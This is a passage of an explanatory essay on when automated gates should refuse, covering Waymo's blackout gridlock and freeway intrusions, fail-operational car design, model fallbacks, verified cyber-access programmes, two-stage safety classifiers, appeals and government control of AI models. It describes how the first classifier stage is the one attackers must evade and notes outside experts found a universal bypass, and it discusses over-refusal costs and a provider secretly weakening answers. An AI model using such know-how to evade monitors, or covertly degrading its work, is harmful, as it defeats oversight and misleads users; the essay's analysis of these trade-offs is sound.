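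In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observed that robotaxis appeared to have stopped in intersections and live lanes, and that some were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently. He speculated that the human assistants may have answered but the cars rejected their advice.

When a single car asks a human for help at a single dark signal, the passenger loses perhaps a minute. When many cars ask at once, each request lengthens the wait for the others, and each stationary car blocks the cars behind it and possibly a fire engine. R therefore depends on how many other refusals are happening at the same time, which the simple form of the cost rule leaves out. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and reported that they had worked in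 smaller outages. They no longer suited a larger fleet in a larger outage.

It is hard to tell how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. The company doesn't say how many requests its cars made or how long they waited. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city had advised residents to stay at home, so traffic would have been bad even without robotaxis.

The blackout also exposed a weakness in the idea of a safe stop. When a driverless car can't complete a trip, it should reach a state that engineers call its "minimal risk condition". Stolte and colleagues disagree with a draft international standard that equated this with a safe state, because a car can reach its minimal risk condition and still be too dangerous to other road users. Smith has been pressing for a minimum standard for the condition. He says that a car which pauses in a live lane, where a human driver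 wouldn't, arguably doesn't qualify as "level 4", the grade of automation in which a car must cope without a human to rescue it.

During the outage Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet so that cars would have information about regional power cuts and could cross dark junctions "more decisively". ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) described dozens of Waymo cars stranded again on 4 July 2026, this time in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, but nobody was hurt.

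A driverless car that keeps going when it should stop can be more dangerous than one that blocks a street. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Similar intrusions into construction zones in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

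Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit at the Route 101 site, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company still stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

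The update after the blackout concerned dark traffic lights, and there is no evidence that it sent cars into a closed freeway lane. The two episodes are better understood as opposite errors by the same fleet, since cars waited at junctions they could have crossed in December 2025 and entered a road they should have stayed out of in November 2026. Making the cars more or less cautious in general would correct one error and worsen the other. No one was injured at Route 101, but that is weak reassurance because construction crews work on foot in such closures and a single collision could kill someone.

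### How a car keeps driving after a fault

When engineers can't make a system safe by stopping it, they have to make it fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. If a human is supervising a car's automation, a faulty steering computer can switch itself off and leave the driver to steer. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021) explain that this doesn't work once the driver is allowed to look away, because switching off the system no longer brings the car to a safe state at once.

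The safety requirements for a BMW system almost reverse the usual idea that shutting down is the safe way to fail. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. The rule that the system must not switch on before its components are ready has grade B, while the rule that it must not switch off by mistake has grade D. This makes sense because a human is still driving before the system switches on, so a false refusal at that point does little harm, whereas a false shutdown at motorway speed could leave nobody in control.

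The BMW design begins with two channels, each able to drive the car. The main channel has its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering. The backup has separate sensors, a simpler computer, and a second set of brakes and steering. There is only one drive unit because losing engine power, unlike losing the brakes, is safe.

Both channels test themselves continuously, and their control units exchange signals. If a unit reports a fault or stops sending signals, the others treat it as failed, shut down the faulty channel and activate the other one. They must do this within 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about seven metres. The program that manages the switchover runs across several control units, each with its own connection to power and data.

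After the change the car must slow down. The backup channel has a less demanding safety grade than the main one, which the engineers justify by the lower speed and the short time it has to work. The car also prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, it makes an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020) divide this final stage into several degraded modes. Their design, from the chipmaker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology, chooses the mode based on what still works.

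| Mode | What has happened | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No fault | Drives normally, with the backup on standby |
| Detour | The backup has a fault | Drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | The main channel has a fault, or conditions have gone beyond what it can handle | Pulls over gently, using the backup |
| Safe stop | The main controller or its network has failed | Cuts power to that controller, then pulls over quickly or stops in its lane |
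| Emergency stop | The backup has failed and the main channel works only in part | Brakes as hard as possible without steering around anything |

A car can move down the table as faults accumulate. In one example, a sensor fails, then the program that monitors it fails, and the car begins a comfort stop. The backup's controller fails before the car reaches the roadside, so the car brakes in an emergency stop. Blind braking is a poor way to stop on a busy road, so the designers use it only when nothing gentler is available.

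### The price of a spare

Duplication is expensive. The Boeing 777's flight controls use three redundant channels and a voting mechanism that compares them. Fu and colleagues consider this too costly for cars, and save money by making the backup simpler than the main channel. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that the expense includes not only the parts but also wiring them, fitting them into the car, calibrating them, testing them together and maintaining them.

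Designing a car to handle a fault costs more if it has to continue its journey at reduced speed than if it only has to pull over, because continuing takes more working equipment. Ferreira and Fallahi used a hypothetical vehicle design to test which parts they could remove without breaking their safety requirements. Deleting components alone saved little. Moving sensors and combining functions produced more options, the best of which reduced lifetime costs by 5.55%. Since the costs are also hypothetical, the figure mainly illustrates their method. The study does suggest that designers can't assume duplicate parts are waste just because they are normally idle.

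Testing is harder too, since the mechanism that switches between channels can itself be faulty. Fu and colleagues checked a mathematical model of their design by computer, searching through its possible states. An early version passed every safety check when its network could hold only one or two messages. With room for three, the search ran for more than ten days and found a deadlock. Reports about a faulty sensor had filled the network, so the command to start the detour couldn't get through. The team fixed this by letting the controller read the waiting reports when it couldn't send its command, and the final model had over a billion states. Ordinary road tests would have been unlikely to find the rare sequence that caused the deadlock.

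Even a thorough search covers only the faults in the model. Fu and colleagues assumed that the car detects every fault, that the power supply never fails and that the backup's network always works. In the BMW design, an undetected fault in normal driving can lead directly to loss of control, and so can a second fault after the backup has taken over. Failures in the two channels must also be independent. Stolte and colleagues argue that properly calling a whole system fail-operational requires knowing every combination of faults that might occur, which they describe as "challenging to say the least".

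A second channel wouldn't have solved Waymo's problem in the blackout either. The company's account mentions no broken part in any car. The cars had to wait because they depended on the same human assistants, and adding hardware to each car wouldn't have shortened the queue for their help.

### Whether there is somewhere safe to stop

The choice between stopping and continuing therefore depends on whether a safe state exists and whether the system can reach it in time. If a system can stop immediately and harmlessly, a backup that keeps it running is a convenience, and the simpler fail-safe design is usually better. An aircraft in flight, by contrast, may be an hour from the nearest airport. A car is an intermediate case. It can stop almost anywhere, but according to an earlier design study that Fu and colleagues cite, finding a good place may take several minutes, during which something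 has to drive the car.

The answer can differ between parts of one machine, as with BMW's single drive unit and duplicated brakes. It can also change during an operation. If a gate refuses to let an AI agent start reorganising a hospital's database, the worst result may be a delay. If it stops the agent halfway, some records may be in the old format and some in the new, and staff may be unable to use either.

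One possible compromise with people who want to refuse when in doubt is a gate that is strict before an operation begins but interrupts one under way only if continuing is clearly worse. Waymo did something like this in November 2026, the week after its cars added to traffic jams on flooded streets. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reported that the company suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 am on 23 November, ahead of more storms. Riders had to find another way to travel, but they knew this before they set out, and no car had to find a safe place to stop in rising water.

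Refusing early works only if someone can foresee the problem. Forecasts show storms in advance, but the cars were already in traffic when the power failed in December 2025.

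## The case for partial refusals, exceptions and appeals

People who want strict gates and people who want operations to keep running mostly argue about when a gate should refuse. Others would rather change what happens when it does. A blocked request can go to a weaker system, users who have proved their identity can face a looser gate, and a person can overrule the gate's decision at the time or correct it later.

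In the cost rule, partial refusals, exceptions and appeals mostly reduce R, the harm of a false refusal, and so justify a stricter gate. Suppose a missed violation is 99 times as harmful as a false refusal with no fallback. The gate should then refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. If a fallback removes nine-tenths of the harm of a false refusal and gives violators nothing they can use, the best threshold drops to about 0.1%. We can therefore learn little about a gate from a high rate of false refusals until we know what happens to the people it refuses.

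### Answering with a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable in Anthropic's apps, the software reruns it on a less capable Opus model. Blocked questions about biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's help page, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

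The user may have done nothing to cause the block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document the user has never opened can trigger one. Switching back to Fable may not help, because the text that triggered the block is still in the conversation and can trigger another.

Developers who build their own software on the models get a flat refusal unless they set up a fallback. They can name up to three other models or let Anthropic choose, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. After one fallback, Anthropic may send the rest of that conversation to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves the developer from paying for the same refusal at every turn, but harmless follow-up questions also get weaker answers.

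Anthropic also charges for AI development requests refused before any output, but not for cybersecurity ones. It says false positive rates are low in the categories it charges for. If a fallback model then answers, the developer pays for that answer too, so a biologist whose question the classifier wrongly flags can pay for both the refusal and the weaker answer.

According to Anthropic, refusals for extracting the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback and usually come from prompts that ask the model to write out its thinking, for example by filling in a form field labelled "reasoning". A developer could easily write such a prompt without wanting to copy the model. Anthropic advises changing the prompt.

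Fallbacks are also least reliable when many people need them at once. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic's system skips it and returns the original refusal. The second model can refuse too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrow set of higher-risk requests that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block or pass to a still weaker model.

OpenAI used a broader fallback for its coding tool Codex when it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and people could get the stronger model back by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases, which would be better for users because one odd-looking request would no longer affect their unrelated work.

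### Weakening answers in secret

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic treated requests related to building advanced language models differently from other requests. If the model's safeguards detected such work, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the passage describing this policy from the model's safety document. The methods included changing the user's prompt, lightly retraining the model, and using "steering vectors", which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

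Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash nevertheless began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease might get worse help with the AI part of their work. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that the classifier would make mistakes because the boundary between frontier model development and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry.

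Anthropic apologised the day after launch and decided that these requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Its safety document, the *System Card* (2026), has a note dated 11 June about the earlier description.

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

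Making the safeguard visible was still the better choice. Somebody who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that her idea doesn't work. The secrecy also made it hard to test the claim that there were very few false positives, because the people who could have reported them didn't know about them.

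### Looser gates for verified users

In February 2026, OpenAI began offering verified access to people who prove their identity and do defensive work. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or to attack it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verifying users changes what a model will do for them. When someone asks for a working attack on a published software flaw to check that a repair has worked, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a safer alternative, such as a tool that finds out-of-date versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable test program to run it on. If the defender then asks to try the attack on a live website, the model refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber,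 which OpenAI gives to a smaller group, carries out the request.

By December 2026, OpenAI had renamed its programme Daybreak, and Anthropic had a similar one with three tiers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Two days |
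| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking repairs | None stated |
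| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security testing | None stated |

Access has widened a lot in a few months. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Now an individual programmer with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes Mythos. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Blue, is less generous with its newest models, since individuals on it get the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as everyone else.

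The programmes still leave out people with honest purposes. Anthropic asks a small testing firm without recognised credentials for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work, so a competent firm in its first year doesn't qualify for the Red Team tier. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Even a well-intentioned firm can do little about these factors. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

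OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised clear, objective criteria and argued that it would be wrong to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Objective criteria produce false refusals too. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals need an approved type of physical security key. In an OpenAI forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant wrote that he passed the identity check but was still told that OpenAI couldn't verify him or that his account was ineligible, though Anthropic had approved him at once. This is only one person's account, but his complaint that support staff couldn't help fits OpenAI's statement that they can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

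OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue users after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic is somewhat more forgiving, since rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Those who qualify for a lower tier can also use it while they wait for a higher one.

### Checking suspicious requests twice

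Verification takes days, but a gate can also run a second check during a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected, which also flagged about 10% of ordinary traffic. A larger, more accurate classifier then checks the flagged exchanges and determines which to refuse.

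If the cheap classifier had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked about 10,000 of every 100,000 exchanges. With the second check, the system blocked about 36. The first classifier's false alarms used some computing time but didn't cause refusals by themselves. The system cost less than a fifth as much to run as an earlier one that used a single large classifier on every exchange, although more than half of that saving came from making the large classifier more efficient.

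The version the team built for production has a first stage that needs even less computation, because it applies a simple formula to numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, this stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

This version offers less protection against first-stage mistakes because the final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the first check and 45% from the second. A confident mistake in the first can therefore outweigh a weak opposing score from the second. The researchers combined the scores because the two checks tend to make different mistakes, and together they caught more attacks. They also found the first check flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the alternatives, so scientists are likely to depend more than other users on the second check being right.

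The main weakness of the design is that the second check only examines what the first one flags. An attacker only has to get past the first check, which uses less compute, so that check has to flag a lot. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version and found one serious weakness but no universal bypass. Paid testers also found no universal bypass in the earlier two-stage version, but experts outside that programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

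### Overrides in hospitals and cars

Sometimes people can't wait for a better check. Medical records software often limits which patients' files a doctor can open, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger in the emergency department can "break the glass" to override the limit. She sees a warning and gives a reason, then the software opens the file and logs what she did so that the hospital can investigate later. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have an emergency procedure for reaching electronic records and a way to record activity in those systems.

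The override relies on deterrence instead of prevention. That is reasonable in a hospital, because the hospital knows who the doctor is and can discipline her, and because a needless look at a file usually does less harm than giving a patient a drug he is allergic to. But an audit the next day would be little use against someone who had obtained help with a biological weapon.

Even in hospitals, the later check can fail. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one hospital's logs and found that staff used the exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the reasons recorded in it so uninformative, that nobody could realistically search it for misuse. The better remedy is probably to widen the normal rules so that staff need exceptions rarely enough for someone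 to check each one.

A gate with an awkward override may be scrapped altogether. Most American cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. It detected people by their weight, so a dog or a heavy bag of groceries could keep the car from starting. The override for faults was a button under the bonnet.

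In October 1974, Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock or accepting it as a way to meet the safety standard. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court called the carmakers' choice of the device "highly unpopular". Yet roadside surveys at the time found that drivers of interlock cars were roughly twice as likely to wear belts as drivers of the previous year's models.

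A better override might have satisfied the drivers with groceries, but it would not necessarily have saved the interlock. Many other drivers objected to a car that made them wear a belt at all. They were complaining about correct refusals, which an exception for mistakes would not have changed.

### Human reviewers and their queues

An operator can also send doubtful cases to a person, as banks do with some card payments. Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 30 cases an hour, or 600 in total. If 900 cases arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After four hours, 1,200 cases are waiting, and a new one waits two hours. If arrivals then fall to 500 an hour, the reviewers need 12 hours to catch up, because they clear only 100 more cases an hour than arrive. Waymo had the same problem during the San Francisco blackout, when its cars all requested help.

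A stricter gate can by itself cause a surge in requests for review. When the bank in the earlier example lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, its refusals rose from 70 to 280. If every refused customer asked for a review, the bank would need four times as many reviewers.

The bank could hire enough people for the worst hour, but most would be idle the rest of the time. It could also tell the reviewers to work faster. To clear 900 cases an hour, each would have to spend 80 seconds on a case instead of two minutes, and people worry that reviewers working at that speed will approve by habit.

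Some experimental evidence supports the worry, even without time pressure. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A gate with a low threshold sends its reviewers mostly legitimate cases, so they may become worse at spotting the rare violation. Airports partly counter this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners see.

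Reviewers can also get into the habit of agreeing with the machine. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a fraud detection system that compared what people had reported with their employers' records and opened a case if the two didn't match. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court ruling on whether they could sue, said the system sent them multiple-choice questions, often through an online account they no longer used, and found them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within ten days. They then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times as much, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

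Michigan stopped making these decisions by computer alone in August 2015. The agency later reviewed 40,195 decisions the computer had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 fraud decisions in which staff had played some part, and found that 44% were wrong. Staff may have prevented many errors, or they may have handled different cases. But with 44% of those decisions wrong, some staff involvement was poor protection for the people accused.

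### What appeals can correct

People accused by MiDAS had a right to appeal within 30 days, but many learned of the decision only when the state began taking their money. An appeal can correct a mistake only if the person knows about the decision and can still challenge it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account, and doesn't let them leave complaints about these decisions entirely to software. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's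 decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These figures are good evidence that appeals repair a great deal of damage. People are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case, so we can't conclude that 30% of all removals are wrong. The error rate could also be higher among people who gave up without complaining. A platform that restores posts without looking closely would also report a high reversal rate, so the figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the complaints.

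Appeals are also much less useful when the need is urgent. If a platform restores a video after a week, its owner has most of what she wanted, but a security team that needs help during an attack has little use for a favourable decision two weeks later.

### Whether exceptions let violators in

People who favour strict gates object that violators will look for the exceptions. A criminal can lie to a reviewer, steal a verified account or use a visible refusal to learn what the classifier detects. That last risk was Anthropic's reason for hiding its safeguards on AI development. The hospital logs show how an exception can become a routine way to get access.

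The cost rule gives a way to judge this. An exception is worth having if the share of violators among the people who use it is below the gate's threshold. Suppose a missed violation is 999 times as harmful as a false refusal, so the threshold is 0.1%, and that 200 of 10,000 people who apply for verified access are malicious. The check admits 80% of the honest applicants, or 7,840 people. If it stops 99% of the malicious ones, two get in, which is about 0.03% of those admitted, and the exception is worthwhile. If it stops only 90%, 20 get in, or about 0.25%, and the operator would do better to refuse everyone. (The numbers are invented.)

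OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make their exceptions hard to abuse. OpenAI blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems even for verified defenders, and its hardware keys make accounts harder to steal. Anthropic generally requires approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Both companies ask for more evidence before giving access to the more dangerous tiers, as the calculation suggests they should.

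People can also get around a control that allows no exceptions. In 1974, some drivers disconnected the seat-belt interlock or fastened the belt behind them, and the regulator had no record of who they were. A verified user who breaks the rules at least leaves a name and a record. Evidence of how often that happens is missing. In describing their programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic don't give the share of approved users they have caught misusing their access, or the share of malicious applicants their checks turn away.

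## The case against a single point of control

Fallbacks, verified access and appeals all leave somebody in charge. OpenAI decides who qualifies for Daybreak, and Anthropic decides what its classifiers block. Opponents of a single point of control worry that whoever is in charge could make a bad decision, give in to pressure or disappear. They may think the current operator is sensible and still not want everybody to depend on that one operator.

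### Failure and control

A single point of control is a party that can shut down a whole system by choosing to. It differs from a single point of failure, which is a part that stops the whole system if it breaks, such as a fuel pump that feeds both engines of an airliner. Engineers guard against a broken part by adding a spare that fails independently, but a spare doesn't help if the same party can switch off both.

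Visa and Mastercard run separate networks, so a fault at one leaves the other working, but a single decision in Washington cut Nicolas Guillou, the sanctioned judge, off from both. Similarly, customers can reach Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which helps in an outage, but all four routes closed in June 2026 because of one letter to Anthropic.

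Recovery also differs, because a broken part needs an engineer, while people affected by a refusal have to persuade the controller, sue it or find another supplier.

### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the order. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

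Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user that evening, including Americans. Its older models kept working. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

The order treated foreigners and Americans differently, but the gate couldn't distinguish them. To take invented numbers, suppose that 2% of a company's users are foreign, and that serving one of them by mistake is 999 times as bad for it as wrongly cutting off an American. The company should then cut off any account with more than a 0.1% chance of being foreign. If it knows nothing about anyone's nationality, every account has a 2% chance, which is 20 times that threshold. It should therefore cut off everybody, even though 98 of every 100 people it refuses are people it was allowed to serve.

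The company can restore access to any group in which foreigners are rare enough, without having to identify the foreigners. If document checks bring the chance that a user is foreign below 0.1% for 70% of the Americans, those users can return immediately. The other 30% stay locked out with the foreigners.

Even a passport wouldn't always show whether someone was a foreign person under the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the rules don't count lawful residents as foreign persons, so a French citizen living permanently in Ohio could have kept her access.

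The government's first concession avoided the problem because Anthropic only had to recognise organisations, which it could do. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the order on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access this way. Fable's ordinary customers had to wait for the controls to end.

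After the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Such checks would make a future order less disruptive but also easier to issue, because quietly shutting out a single nationality may not produce the outcry that shutting out hundreds of millions of people does.

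### The government's reasons

Anthropic objected the same evening to how the government had used its control. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the government had given only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. It argued that recalling a model for such a flaw would, if applied to everyone, stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

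In his letter, Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited two legal powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest public explanation when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

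Officials had some reason to act quickly. If a foreign intelligence service could have used Fable to find unknown flaws in American systems, it might have needed only a weekend, and nobody could have taken the results back. Public evidence suggests this danger was small, since weaker models could do the same work. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government hasn't published its own assessment.

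Kessler also explained how one department could act alone. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application as well. A letter telling a company that it needs a licence doesn't require their review, and this one didn't get it. One department could therefore stop the service, but restarting it through the licence procedure involved four. In the end Lutnick withdrew the order instead.

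The legal basis is doubtful too. The military-intelligence rule applies to a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the export bureau published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 holding that remote use of software isn't an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think it lacks that power now. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the controls ended a week later.

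Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary route. Once a government has shown that it will restrict a model, companies may comply without it having to do so again.

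### The Pentagon's fear of a veto

The Pentagon worried about the opposite, that a private company could stop the government. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic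 refused, and Hegseth applied the label.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. If his account is accurate, commanders would have needed a company's permission during an operation, at least for those two uses.

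In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and couldn't see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, Axios reported. The California court found that the government had offered nothing to rebut this. A deployed Claude model is a fixed copy on somebody else's system. Anthropic can't access it or see what users ask, and can change its behaviour only by training a new version, which the Pentagon tests before accepting.

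The main technical difference from the June suspension is that the Pentagon held its own copies, which Anthropic could not have withdrawn. Fable ran on a service that Anthropic could withdraw, so it could obey the order within hours. A supplier has little power to suddenly cut off a customer that holds its own copy.

The supplier still has influence over the next version. The appeals court in Washington relied on this point when it ruled for the Pentagon, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The point is fair, since a two-year-old model may be nearly useless. But influence over upgrades takes effect much more slowly than a kill switch. The customer can test the new version, keep the old one for a while and look for another supplier, and Hegseth said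 the Pentagon had plenty of those.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
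| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is about sabotage and subversion | No, only what the supplier does |
| Result | The court set the label aside | The court upheld the label, 2–1 |

The courts reached opposite results, but their rulings aren't strictly contradictory because the laws define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. They disagree more sharply about Hegseth's motives. Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the formal decision, saying they were "very close" to a contract, which is odd if he thought the company might sabotage his systems. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

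Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. His argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having any ill will, because a commander who is unsure whether a tool will refuse a request may plan as though he didn't have it.

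Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the majority had merely transferred the veto to the Pentagon. Whoever replaces Anthropic will know that the Pentagon may call it a national security threat if it insists on its own restrictions. Anthropic made the same complaint on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It said the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

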